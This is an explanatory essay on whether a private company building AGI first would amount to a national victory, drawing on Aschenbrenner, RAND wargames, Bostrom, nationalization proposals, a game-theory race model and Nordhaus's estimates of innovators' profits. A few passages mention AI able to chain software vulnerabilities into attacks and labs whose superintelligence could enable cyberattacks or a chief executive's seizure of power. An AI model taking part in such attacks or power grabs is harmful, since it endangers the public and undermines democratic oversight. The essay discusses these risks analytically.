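# Whether a private laboratory reaching AGI first amounts to a national victory

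## What it would mean for a country to win when a company builds AGI first

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. The companies closest to building one include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments tend to describe the same effort as a contest between nations. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House said the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI and compared it to the space race. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins super intelligence wins", according to a Fox News account cited in Stan's *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026). He added that the country was leading China "by a lot", according to a Reuters report published in The Straits Times as *Trump at UN* (2026).

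The race to AGI differs from the space race in one important respect. NASA, a government agency, ran the Moon landings, but a private company would own the first AGI, employ the people who built it and make most of the decisions about it. The White House accepts this arrangement. In the same plan, it promised the conditions for "private-sector-led innovation" and left the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer". Trump also wants technology companies to build and pay for their own power plants, as IANS's *Trump vows to keep US ahead of China in AI* (2026) reported. But the president and the companies do not always want the same thing. Kovac (2026), in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had recently called for more regulation and for "pacing" the technology,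 and that Trump refused. It is therefore unclear what the United States would win if one of their companies reached AGI first.

### Where the line lies

Part of the difficulty is that AGI has no agreed definition. Kannegieter (2024), writing in the legal and security journal Lawfare, describes it as technology that can complete and automate complex knowledge work at or above the human level. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, prefers the scale of AGI "levels" developed by the researcher Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues. In *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a January 2025 memo to the US president, the think tank expected the next level within the year and placed the "virtuoso" levels further off. Anthropic uses the term "transformative AI" and describes it as a "country of geniuses in a data center".

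Strategists generally use "superintelligence" for something beyond AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) makes the best-known case for an American victory, uses it to mean AI systems much smarter than humans. The US government now uses the word for the whole field. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of an "Era of Super Intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

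What "first" means depends on whether AGI is a single threshold, which one company would cross before the others, or a series of levels. With levels, an American company could reach one first and a Chinese company the next, and each government could claim the win. The size of the lead is a separate question. Aschenbrenner thinks a two-year lead would produce a very different world from a two-month lead, though either would count as being first.

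### What the company would have

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. On the day it builds AGI, it has the model file, code, staff and contracts.

The file contains the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, which is why Aschenbrenner describes theft of the weights as theft of the superintelligence itself. A thief could skip the training and use the copy to start building its successor.

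The code and research notes contain the methods. Aschenbrenner credits better algorithms with at least half of AI progress, and he thinks an insider could convey the essential recipe in an hour's call. He argues that Chinese engineers already train large models and so have the tacit knowledge that some people say a thief would lack, meaning the staff's unwritten skill in keeping a large, delicate training run going. Later events mostly support him. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, put American models only "at least several months" ahead, though it attributed much of that closeness to smuggled chips and copied outputs as well as to Chinese talent.

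The contracts are for compute, meaning the chips and data centers that train models and then run them for customers. A company that wants large-scale compute must often sign long-term contracts with the biggest cloud providers, as the White House observed in its plan. Those providers rely on a chain of chip companies that Anthropic traces through Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. So a good part of what makes the weights valuable belongs to other companies, and some of it is in other countries. A government that took only the weights could run the model if it had the chips, but it might struggle to improve it.

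### The case for a national victory

Aschenbrenner's version is the strongest. In his scenario, AGI automates research, including AI research, and soon produces superintelligence. Billions of automated scientists then work on weapons day and night and make a century of military progress in less than a decade. His example of what a technological gap does in war is the 1991 Gulf War, in which he puts the American-led coalition 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could open a gap as wide as that, and might even let the leading country destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could fire. If AI research speeds up sharply, a lead of a few months could be enough. In his scenario, robots also automate physical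 labor, growth reaches tens of percent a year, and the leading country's economy pulls far ahead of the others.

Each of these steps is open to dispute, and Aschenbrenner concedes that unknown frictions could slow things down. For the present question, the weak point is his claim that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't", because a company can have it before its country's army does. He bridges this gap by forecasting, in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, that the US government will be in charge of the effort by 2027 or 2028, whether or not it formally owns the labs. Without government control, he thinks it "quite plausible" that individual chief executives would have the power to overthrow the US government. On his own account, then, a company that built AGI first and stayed independent would be a danger to its home country. His second condition is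 that the labs become far more secure. Otherwise, he expects China to steal the algorithms or the weights and match the United States anyway.

Aschenbrenner founded an investment fund for AGI after OpenAI fired him in April 2024, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. His stake in the matter is a reason to look closely at the steps of his argument that he covers quickly, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

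The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, treats AGI as the next general-purpose technology after electrification and digitization, and promises the United States "dominance for the next century" if its government organizes for it. It compares the United States with China by counting their companies' assets as national ones. The American assets include Google's and OpenAI's models, 897 new AI companies in 2023 and private investment almost nine times China's. The think tank's recommendations, however, suggest that an American lab's success would not automatically give the government access. It points out that the United States has no explicitly named national AGI program, and it wants an AGI cluster on a military installation near Washington, led by a general officer, to provide "ready government access". It leaves the question of nationalization for the government to clarify.

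Anthropic, itself a contender, makes the case in more measured terms. It expects a continuing contest rather than a race with a finish line, on four fronts: the intelligence of the models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability through the economic upheaval. Being ahead still matters a great deal to Anthropic because it believes the political system in which the most advanced AI arises will shape the rules for everyone. Its main example is its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them into attacks. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, Anthropic writes, the Chinese Communist Party "would have had first access" and could have used it against American infrastructure.

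In the American half of the comparison, Anthropic built the model and released it in April 2026 to "select partners". The essay therefore assumes that the ruling party benefits directly from a Chinese lab's success, while an American lab decides, within the law, who benefits from its own. In the second of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, Chinese labs stay a few months behind with the help of American chips and copied outputs, and China puts AI to work faster. The democracies then have no security advantage "despite having developed the technology first". Anthropic proposes tighter chip controls and action against copying, which would also handicap its Chinese competitors, so it is arguing for its business as well as for its country.

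### Four things a country might gain

These authors worry about different failures because "winning" stands for several different gains. Four are worth keeping apart.

Income is the ordinary economic gain a country gets from taxes, dividends, wages, and cheaper or better goods at home. It depends less on who builds the model than talk of a race suggests. The White House said in its plan that the bottleneck is the "limited and slow adoption" of AI by large, established organizations, and a country can adopt AI well or badly regardless of who invented it.

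Use means the government can run the model for its own purposes, including military ones. The proposed cluster near Washington is meant to secure use.

Denial means that the government can keep the model, or its capabilities, from rivals. Denial fails in Anthropic's second scenario, and Aschenbrenner expects theft to destroy this gain.

Command means that the government decides what a lab builds, releases or stops. Aschenbrenner considers it indispensable. The Trump administration has been less enthusiastic in public. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them on the day of the renaming order. However, Trump told the UN that law enforcement would rein in the sector if necessary.

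A country can easily have one of these without the rest. A defense ministry that downloads a foreign open-weight model, whose weights are published for anyone to run, can use the model. But it collects no tax from the developer, cannot keep the same file from its enemies, and has no say over the next version. Some countries in Southeast Asia are closer to the opposite position. Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in data centers there, on American chips that they cannot legally buy for use in China, according to Financial Times reporting that Anthropic cites. The host countries presumably earn wages, rents and taxes from this, but hosting does not by itself let them run the models or decide who gets them.

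The gains can also work against each other. A lab that sells worldwide earns more income, but it also gives rivals more opportunities to copy its models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation requires only the kind of access a customer has, not stolen weights. Anthropic reports that Chinese labs have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this. Anthropic wants the US government to promote AI exports and to stop distillation, and whether a government can do both at once is an open question.

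### Who else has a claim

The home government is the government of the country where the lab has its headquarters and is subject to the law. It is only one claimant, and it isn't always easy to identify. For example, Google DeepMind has its head office in London, but its parent company is American.

The company that builds AGI benefits before its country does. It receives the revenue and, unless someone overrules it, decides who may use the model and at what price. Its investors, who may live anywhere, have a claim on any remaining profit. Cloud providers and chipmakers are in a safer position than the company or its investors, because they are paid while the race is still going on, even by labs that spend heavily and fail.

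Users may gain more than any of these. Economists call the benefit users receive beyond the price they pay consumer surplus, and it easily reaches people in other countries. With access to Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. Firefox is free and used worldwide, so a user in Brazil or India gets the same safer browser as a user in Ohio. It would be odd to count all of that benefit as an American gain, or to leave out the part that reaches Americans.

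Rival states may also benefit from a company's AGI by buying access, downloading open weights, or distilling or stealing the model. They may also lose outright if the leader uses the model against them, and Aschenbrenner's argument is almost entirely about that possibility. He would therefore see a lead that made every rival somewhat richer but left the military balance unchanged as a failure, though an economist would see it as a success.

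### What the evidence can show

No lab has produced a system that all sides accept as AGI, so nobody has observed what such a system does for the country where its maker is based. All the evidence is indirect, and it is more relevant to some of the four gains than to others.

Strategists' arguments and government exercises can reveal the assumptions behind a claim of victory and how officials might behave under pressure, but the participants in an exercise are guessing too. Economic theory can explain when an inventor keeps the gains from an invention and when they go to imitators and customers, though it deals with income far more than power. The history of earlier inventions shows real outcomes, but none of those inventions could take over the work of its inventors.

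Ownership filings, accounts and tax records are more reliable evidence. They can establish who has a claim on the leading labs' money today, though a company that had AGI might earn on a very different scale and make new deals with its suppliers and its government. Data on use and on the spread of capabilities can test denial directly, since they show how long past leads have lasted. Legal analysis can settle what a government may order a company to do, but only actual confrontations show whether the government would dare to give the order and whether the company would comply. Washington and the AI companies had several such confrontations in 2026. In China, the state is supposed to have far more control over companies, so a comparison with China can help test whether tighter control turns a company's success into a government's.

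## Strategists' arguments and government exercises

A private company's AGI would become a national one if the government took charge of the work before the company finished it. Aschenbrenner expects this to happen, and much of the debate over who should control AGI is a reply to him.

### Whether the state will step in first

In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects an alarming demonstration, such as a model that helps novices make biological weapons or hacks critical systems on its own, to convince scientists, executives and officials that AGI is close. He expects the mood in Washington to change around 2026 or 2027. In his scenario, Congress then pays for chips and power, the leading labs "voluntarily" merge, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site. He compares the arrangement to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin,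 and expects private firms to develop civilian uses later, as Boeing did when it used its bomber technology for the 707 airliner.

For this to happen, officials have to see AGI coming and then act faster than the labs. Aschenbrenner's model is the spring of 2020, when the United States went from dismissing Covid to shutting down within weeks, and Congress appropriated trillions of dollars. His other model, the Manhattan Project, started more slowly. He writes that Einstein's letter went to the president in 1939, Enrico Fermi had to wait months for a first $6,000, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. No private company was building an atomic bomb during that delay, but several are trying to build AGI, so a similar delay could mean that the government steps in only after one of them has succeeded.

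*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* raises a different problem with the analogy. Washington can keep AGI from China only if building it requires a hard step that Washington can stop China from reproducing. The essay's author doubts that "cognitive scaffolding", the software around a model that helps it carry out longer tasks, is such a step, because a few engineers at the author's own startup built a good version in a few months. On this view, a government could take charge of the project and still fail to keep AGI from China.

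*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* is the most careful attempt to estimate the probability of Aschenbrenner's forecast. It reports a 2025 workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The organizers asked participants to suppose that an AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold first appears in the United States by the end of 2035, and to estimate how likely it is that a government-led project built it. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when training started and stopped and acquired the finished model.

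Participants gave a government project an average probability of 34%, with an average 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%. The 34% consisted of 14% for a consortium of labs led by the government, 9% for a single contractor, 4% for a government laboratory, 4% for nationalization partway through, and 3% for legal compulsion. The policy experts put the probability of a government project at 40%, and the forecasters put it at 28%.

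Four participants thought that the government would rather support the private sector than lead, and four thought that the system might arrive too soon for a slow-moving government. Three thought that the government was more likely to acquire a system that already existed, which the workshop's definition excludes. But a government that took a copy the week after a company finished would have use of the model without having led its development. So 34% is probably too low an estimate of the chance that the government would end up with use, and it doesn't measure denial.

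The estimate also depends on what AGI is compared with. The organizers showed participants 35 earlier American innovations, in which the government had led 78% of the megaprojects but only 23% of the AI developments. Eight of the eleven participants then raised their estimates, mostly by small amounts. Eleven people's opinions are weak evidence, though better than one person's confidence, and by their estimates the private route is about twice as likely as Aschenbrenner's.

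### Control without ownership

Strictly speaking, nationalization means the state takes ownership of a company. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project (2025)* describes a single project under direct government control as the extreme end of a spectrum, and most of the possibilities fall short of that. In 2024, a thesis called soft nationalization emerged as an alternative to Aschenbrenner's project. According to this thesis, Washington will gradually gain the control it wants through rules, contracts and pressure, while the labs remain private.

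According to this argument, a government would take ownership of a lab only as a last resort. It would want secure weights, access for its military and intelligence agencies, and some way of keeping dangerous capabilities from China, but it has little obvious reason to want to run a subscription chatbot. It can pursue its aims with reporting duties, limits on customers, security clearances and procurement contracts, adding these one at a time as its worries grow. Taking over Google's AI lab would mean a legal and political fight with one of the world's largest companies over a unit that is closely integrated with the rest of the business.

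*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 essay in the Cairo Review, describes three stages through which government control of AI labs might grow. In the first, visibility, labs report on their models and large computing clusters and let officials test them. In the second, conditional permission, the government has a say over risky deployments, releases of weights and who counts as a trusted user. In the third, operational integration, labs do classified development work, reserve capacity for the government and run selected models in secure facilities. The essay says that visibility had partly arrived by mid-2026, and predicts that the labs will end up resembling defense contractors, privately owned but obliged to put the government first in a crisis.

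Sam Altman made a similar guess in March 2026. He said nationalization did not "seem super likely on the current trajectory" but that a close partnership with governments was very important, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

Each of these stages would give the government something different. With visibility, officials know what a lab has but cannot use it or keep it from anyone. Conditional permission gives them a veto, which can help with denial but is only part of command. Officials can stop a release, but the lab still chooses what to research next. Operational integration lets them use what the lab has. None of the stages adds income beyond the taxes and wages that the country would collect anyway.

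Time is again the weak point, because a government can tighten its control step by step only if it gets enough warning. The Cairo Review lists four events that could push Washington further: a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, military dependence on frontier models, a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough, and a training run that officials learn about too late. If that training run produced AGI, the government would be trying to get control of a company that already had it. Aschenbrenner rejects ordinary regulation because he expects the situation to change every week. But his own project would be even more vulnerable to a lack of time, because merging several rival labs would surely take longer than ordering one lab to delay a release.

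Soft nationalization therefore looks like the better forecast of the two, partly because it commits its supporters to so little that almost any new rule can count as evidence for it. Governments also license banks and inspect airlines, but nobody calls a bank's profits a national victory because the government licenses it. The important questions are which decisions the government can make for the lab and what drawbacks that control has. The Cairo Review essay points out that each new power over releases makes open-weight models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive to foreign users who fear Washington's discretion; greater government control could therefore reduce income.

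### Private companies with owners everywhere

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that private companies develop AGI under ordinary law, with shareholders from as many countries as possible. He thinks the present arrangement already comes close to this. He would also have the government promise not to take the companies over.

Bostrom's model has two forms. In the one-company form, OGI-1, a publicly traded firm that he calls "AGI Corp" gets official help to finish first by a wide margin. The government might subsidize it, waive antitrust rules so that it can buy competitors, or restrict competitors' access to chips. In the several-company form, OGI-N, no company gets this special treatment. Bostrom does not choose between them. A single company and its government have more influence over the outcome, because when there are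 several companies, a lab that refuses to build something harmful may just leave the business to a competitor. But a single company also faces less competition, so there is less pressure on it to pass the gains on to customers.

Foreigners, including the governments of rival powers, could buy shares in either form, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Bostrom would partly separate shareholders' voting power from their claim on profits. Anyone might buy a basic share with one vote, while shares carrying ten or a thousand votes could be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. The host government would keep its normal powers, so it could block a product, vet technical staff or halt development of more advanced models until the company met safety standards. But it would promise not to nationalize the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreign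 shareholders to sell.

Bostrom wants the company to have investors from many countries, partly for strategic reasons. People who own part of it have a personal interest in defending it against seizure, and a rival government that shares in the profits and votes has less reason to start a dangerous race of its own. He also argues that international ownership would be fairer. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. If the United States nationalized AGI and gave every American an equal stake, about 4.2% of the world's people would share all of it, which gives a coefficient of 1 − 0.042, or roughly 0.96. Bostrom estimates the figure for global stock ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. Even the present unequal distribution of shares would therefore spread the gains more evenly across the world than an equal division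 among Americans.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that people would hold AGI shares about as widely as they hold shares in general. Founders and early investors with large stakes could easily make ownership more concentrated than that. The arithmetic also gives a foreigner's gain the same weight as an American's. That is reasonable if the aim is fairness to humanity, but a president who wanted a national victory could read the same figures as an argument for nationalization.

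A harder problem is whether anyone would believe the United States' promise not to seize the company, since it would have to keep that promise just when seizing the company looked most valuable. Bostrom suggests putting some of the data centers in other countries, as far as security permits, so that those countries could seize them if Washington broke its word. But more sites in more countries would also give spies more targets, which is partly why Aschenbrenner wants the data centers in the United States. Under Bostrom's model, the home country would still collect taxes and hold a veto, but it would share the profits and some of the votes.

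### Whether a company's nationality matters

Americans had a version of this argument in the early 1990s, when they were worried about Japan. In "Who Is Us?", in the Harvard Business Review in 1990, Robert Reich compared two companies. One has American owners, managers and headquarters but does much of its research and manufacturing abroad. The other has foreign owners but does that work in the United States with American employees. Reich thought the second company mattered more to the country's prosperity. He argued that money and factories move across borders while the skills of the workforce largely stay, so a government should care more about the work done on its territory than about who owns the company.

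The economist Laura Tyson replied to Reich in "They Are Not Us", published in The American Prospect in 1991. She pointed out that American multinationals still kept most of their assets, sales and jobs at home. She also worried about relying on a few foreign suppliers for critical technologies, since those suppliers might answer to their own governments. Reich and Tyson both joined the Clinton administration in 1993, he as labor secretary and she as the president's chief economic adviser.

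The leading American AI companies resemble the firms that Tyson described in where they do their work. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal writes that the United States had about 75% of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters as of May 2025, with China second at 15%. But the companies' customers and investors can be anywhere, which is closer to Reich's picture. Google DeepMind fits both of Reich's examples, the first from an American point of view and the second from a British one.

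Reich is more useful on income, because jobs, taxes and the use of AI at home bring a country money whoever owns the lab. Tyson is more useful on denial and command, since a government can give orders far more easily to a company with its headquarters and data centers at home. AGI would also weaken the basis of Reich's argument. If machines could do most intellectual work, a skilled workforce would be a less distinctive national asset, and it would matter more who owned the machines and whose law applied to them.

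### Companies as powers of their own

Segal, however, doubts that a lab is simply part of its country's power. He calls the frontier labs "powerful geopolitical actors in their own right", largely because they understand their models better than regulators do. They might set technical standards before governments can, or cut off a weaker state's access to models in a dispute over taxes. Segal quotes the political analyst Ian Bremmer, who writes that technology companies exercise "a form of sovereignty" over digital space. If this is right, a company that reached AGI first would have won for itself, and its home government would have to bargain with it.

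As evidence, Segal cites the roughly $3.3 billion the US government spent on nondefense AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year and the more than $109 billion in private American AI investment in 2024. The comparison exaggerates the gap because the government figure excludes defense research, while the private figure includes investment of every kind. Even so, companies clearly pay for most of the work, which was not true of nuclear physics or space exploration.

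Sovereignty seems too strong a word for the power labs have in the United States. A lab may be able to refuse service to a small foreign country, but it cannot easily move its American data centers beyond the reach of American courts, regulators and police. Segal cites the Pentagon's decision to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk while Anthropic's Claude was supporting US military operations in Iran. The military needed Claude, but Anthropic could not prevent the government from punishing it. Segal concludes that nobody has settled who should govern AI. He urges officials to build strong relations with the labs, partly because foreign partners may stop trusting American technology if Washington politicizes its relationship with them.

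AGI could change the balance of power between labs and governments. Segal thinks labs with superintelligence might be able to launch cyberattacks or make new weapons to seize power, which is close to Aschenbrenner's fear of a coup by a chief executive. Bremmer's description would fit such a company much better than it fits today's labs. But by the time a government had proof of this, it would be in a poor position to act.

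### Calls for public ownership

Some people from quite different parts of politics conclude that the state should own the labs. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025), Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, wants closer cooperation between government and industry and accepts nationalization if necessary, because he worries that the United States could otherwise lose.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman argues from the left. In *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, written for Forever Wars in late 2025, he argued that if AI is as vital to national security as the industry's executives say, it is too important to leave to a few billionaires. He expected an AI bubble to burst and the companies to ask for a bailout, when the government could demand terms "just pennies shy of confiscatory". He conceded that existing law might not allow outright nationalization. In *No Bailouts,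 Just Confiscations* (2026), he made clear that he wanted the owners to get nothing, and called the matter "a sovereignty question".

The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders would also act after a crash. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose splitting each company in two. A national laboratory would develop the models, and something like a public water or power utility would run the computers. They want models that are open and responsive to the public, and they would drop the pursuit of AGI altogether. (They disagree with Senator Bernie Sanders, who would give the public half the stock of the big AI companies, as they explain in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*.)

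Both proposals work best if the companies fail. A lab that had just built AGI could probably borrow easily, so the government would lose the leverage of a bailout. Ackerman's premise about national security would apply even more strongly to such a lab, but his method of taking control would be much weaker. Schneier and Sanders barely address this scenario because they doubt the commercial case for AGI. Their plan would also give up much of the ability to keep the technology from rivals, who could use an open model too.

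State ownership also doesn't guarantee public control. Ackerman wants the people to win, but the people did not control the Manhattan Project in any ordinary sense. Bostrom points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and that Harry Truman, the vice president, learned of it only after Roosevelt died. A president who owned the only AGI might be harder to restrain than a lab's chief executive whom the president could still restrain. Aschenbrenner answers that constitutions, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have checked governments for centuries, while the labs' special governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them. His point about the labs is fair, but the checks on government are less reassuring when its AI could replace many of the officials and soldiers who might refuse.

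Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had already argued against public ownership in June 2026. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* responds to Bernie Sanders and to reports that the Trump administration had discussed taking shares in the labs, but most of its argument also applies to Ackerman. Thierer opposes every version of nationalization. He uses "soft" nationalization to mean public shareholdings and profit-sharing deals, whereas the 2024 thesis concerned control without ownership.

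Thierer argues that nobody knows in advance which AI designs will work, so the country needs many firms trying different approaches. He says a government with a stake in some of them would protect those firms, which would learn to please officials instead of customers. He cites the old Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and fares. Its chairman, Alfred Kahn, concluded that it served the airlines so faithfully that it had to be abolished. Thierer also cites the Trump administration's use of its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. He fears for free speech too, because officials with power over an AI company could influence what its models tell people.

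This is a good argument for keeping many competing labs, and it is strongest on income. It is less convincing when a single company has pulled far ahead, because little competition is left to protect. Thierer would handle the dangers with general taxes and regulation. Whether those would be enough depends on how dangerous the model is, and he and Aschenbrenner start from very different assumptions about that.

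### What players did in RAND's exercise

These authors all guess at what officials would do, while the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, has asked people to play the officials in its Day After AGI exercises. According to a RAND report, the exercises imitate a meeting of the president's senior national security advisers. Players take the roles of those advisers, someone plays the national security adviser, and the group has to recommend a course of action to the president.

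RAND draws its players from government, research, technology and industry. Rich Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a session. Sessions were about the same size in a later set of exercises about an AI-made virus, which had 119 participants in ten sessions, including senior officials, analysts and specialists (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, another *Infinite Potential* report).

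The Two Moonshots scenario comes closest to the question of a private company reaching AGI first. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of it. First, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a program to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for direct government support.

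Players first had to decide whether to believe the Chinese timetable and the company's announcement. Both rested on technical claims that a government would struggle to check, and the players wanted it to have people who could. They also argued about what it would mean to be first. Players who thought AGI would give whoever had it a lasting advantage favored a more aggressive response, even if it meant cutting short the government's normal procedures and making relations with China less stable. Players who worried more about the dangers of AGI itself were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. The players also disagreed about how much time was available, partly because they meant different things by "AGI".

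When discussing how to help companies, the players debated what was holding the labs back. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving labs access to sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted a framework for dealing with the companies. RAND's main findings list these forms of help but no conditions for them, such as a veto over release or a guaranteed copy of the model. That omission matters to the question of national victory because a company that asks the government for help gives it a chance to bargain. A government that helped without conditions could end up with a stronger company and no more control over it than before.

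The players' disagreement about first-mover advantage also exists outside the game, among RAND's own researchers and their readers. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that expecting an overwhelming and lasting advantage could itself drive a dangerous race. They would rather make the American AI industry resilient than stake everything on being first.

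An exercise like this cannot measure how often a government would help a company, because the designers chose the crisis and wrote the company's request for help. A real company might keep quiet, go to investors, or negotiate with several governments. The players also don't risk losing an election or a fortune, and they can't find out whether AGI would really have given China a lasting lead, because the game involves no actual AGI. Girven describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction, which seems right.

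Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game about possible AI futures, over four years. They list the difficulty of aligning corporate and national interests among the main lessons. This is only the facilitators' judgment of a game, but it suggests that these interests readily conflict once players have to consider companies as well as states.

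### A race with no companies in it

Game theory can make the same omission easier to see. The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race as a game between two countries. Each country either keeps a baseline pace or accelerates and gives less attention to safety. Exactly one country gets AGI first and receives a benefit A, while the other receives a smaller benefit B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability x, which is less than one half.

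The expected payoffs for one country are then:

| Its own choice | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Accelerate | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If the rival accelerates, the country always does better by accelerating too, because it bears the loss c either way. If the rival holds back, accelerating is better only when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. The first factor is the increase in the country's chance of winning, and the second is the gain from winning rather than losing.

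Suppose that A is 100, B is 40, x is 0.3 and c is 10. If both countries hold back, each expects 70. A country that accelerates alone expects 72, so both are tempted to accelerate, and each ends up with 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does what is best for itself and both do worse than if they had held back. If c rises to 15, accelerating alone brings only 67, so restraint becomes stable, provided that each country trusts the other to hold back. The paper concludes that cooperation could be possible if both countries believe the risks are serious and have ways to check what the other is doing.

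They also consider a race that lasts for many rounds, with a chance p in each round that AGI does not arrive. The countries earn C per round if both hold back, and a country that accelerates alone earns F. Restraint is stable when ((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) is less than C − F. If AGI is likely to arrive soon, p is small and the prize for being first matters most. If AGI is far off, the per-round earnings matter more.

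Abraham and colleagues leave companies out of their model. They assume that governments set the pace and companies follow, and they assign the whole benefit, A, to the winning country. They acknowledge both simplifications and suggest adding private firms and distinguishing between the gains from developing AGI and the gains from adopting it. These changes can quite easily alter the conclusions.

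If the winning country in the example with c at 10 keeps only 80 of the 100, because the rest goes to foreign investors and customers, its gain from accelerating alone falls to 0.2 × (80 − 40), or 8, which is less than the cost of 10. The country would then prefer to hold back as long as its rival did. But suppose its leading company expects 20 from being first and 5 from being second, and would bear only 1 of the cost of a catastrophe. The company would gain 0.2 × (20 − 5), or 3, from accelerating, which is more than its cost of 1, so it would speed up even though the country would rather wait. The longer version of the game has a similar problem, since F for a company includes the revenue from releasing a better product before its competitors do.

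These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on what A consists of. Foreign shareholders can take part of a profit, but not part of a military advantage in the same way. If most of A is military, the country's payoff depends on whether its government can use the company's model and keep it from rivals. If most of A is income, the payoff depends on how much of the profit stays in the country rather than going to imitators, customers and investors elsewhere.

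## Economic theory of who keeps the gains from an invention

Value capture is the share of an invention's total benefit that a given party keeps. If a new machine saves a factory $100 and the inventor charges $7 for it, the inventor captures 7% of the value and the factory keeps the other $93, at least until competition forces it to cut its prices. A country whose company builds AGI would gain from both shares, because the inventor and some of the buyers are based there. How much it gains depends on how they divide the value and how many of the people on each side are its residents.

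### What inventors have kept in the past

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus made a much-quoted estimate of the profits that innovators earn beyond the normal return on their investment and risk. He named these profits after the economist Joseph Schumpeter.

Nordhaus started with a competitive industry in which every company produces at cost C₀ and the price equals that cost. An inventor then finds a way to produce at a lower cost, C₁, and keeps a fraction α of the saving. The new price is:

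P₁ = C₁ + α(C₀ − C₁)

If the cost falls from $100 to $80 and α is 0.07, the price falls to $81.40. The inventor makes $1.40 on each unit and the customer saves $18.60.

The inventor's share then shrinks as patents expire, competitors copy the invention or work around it, and better products arrive. Nordhaus assumed that it shrinks at a steady rate λ, so that after θ years the inventor keeps αe^(−λθ) of the saving. At 20% a year, a 7% share falls to about 2.6% after five years and to less than 1% after ten. In an industry where productivity grows steadily at a rate g, profits from new inventions keep replacing those that fade, and the extra profit settles at this proportion of costs:

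αg / (λ − g)

To estimate α, Nordhaus used Bureau of Labor Statistics data on US nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001. He compared property owners' income, as a share of total costs, with the growth of multifactor productivity, which is output per unit of labor and capital combined. If innovators kept much of the value of their inventions, this income should have risen noticeably when productivity grew faster, but it rose only a little. Eight versions of the calculation gave values of α between 5.9% and 10.4%, and Nordhaus took 7% as his central estimate.

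He could not estimate the decay rate from the same data because some of the results were negative, which makes no sense. He therefore set it at 20% a year, in line with evidence on how long companies keep renewing their patents. The initial share, α, depends heavily on this choice. His estimates of it run from 1.5% to 5.2% with 10% decay, and from 13.7% to 20.9% with 40% decay. The lifetime share changes less, because a higher initial share goes with faster decay.

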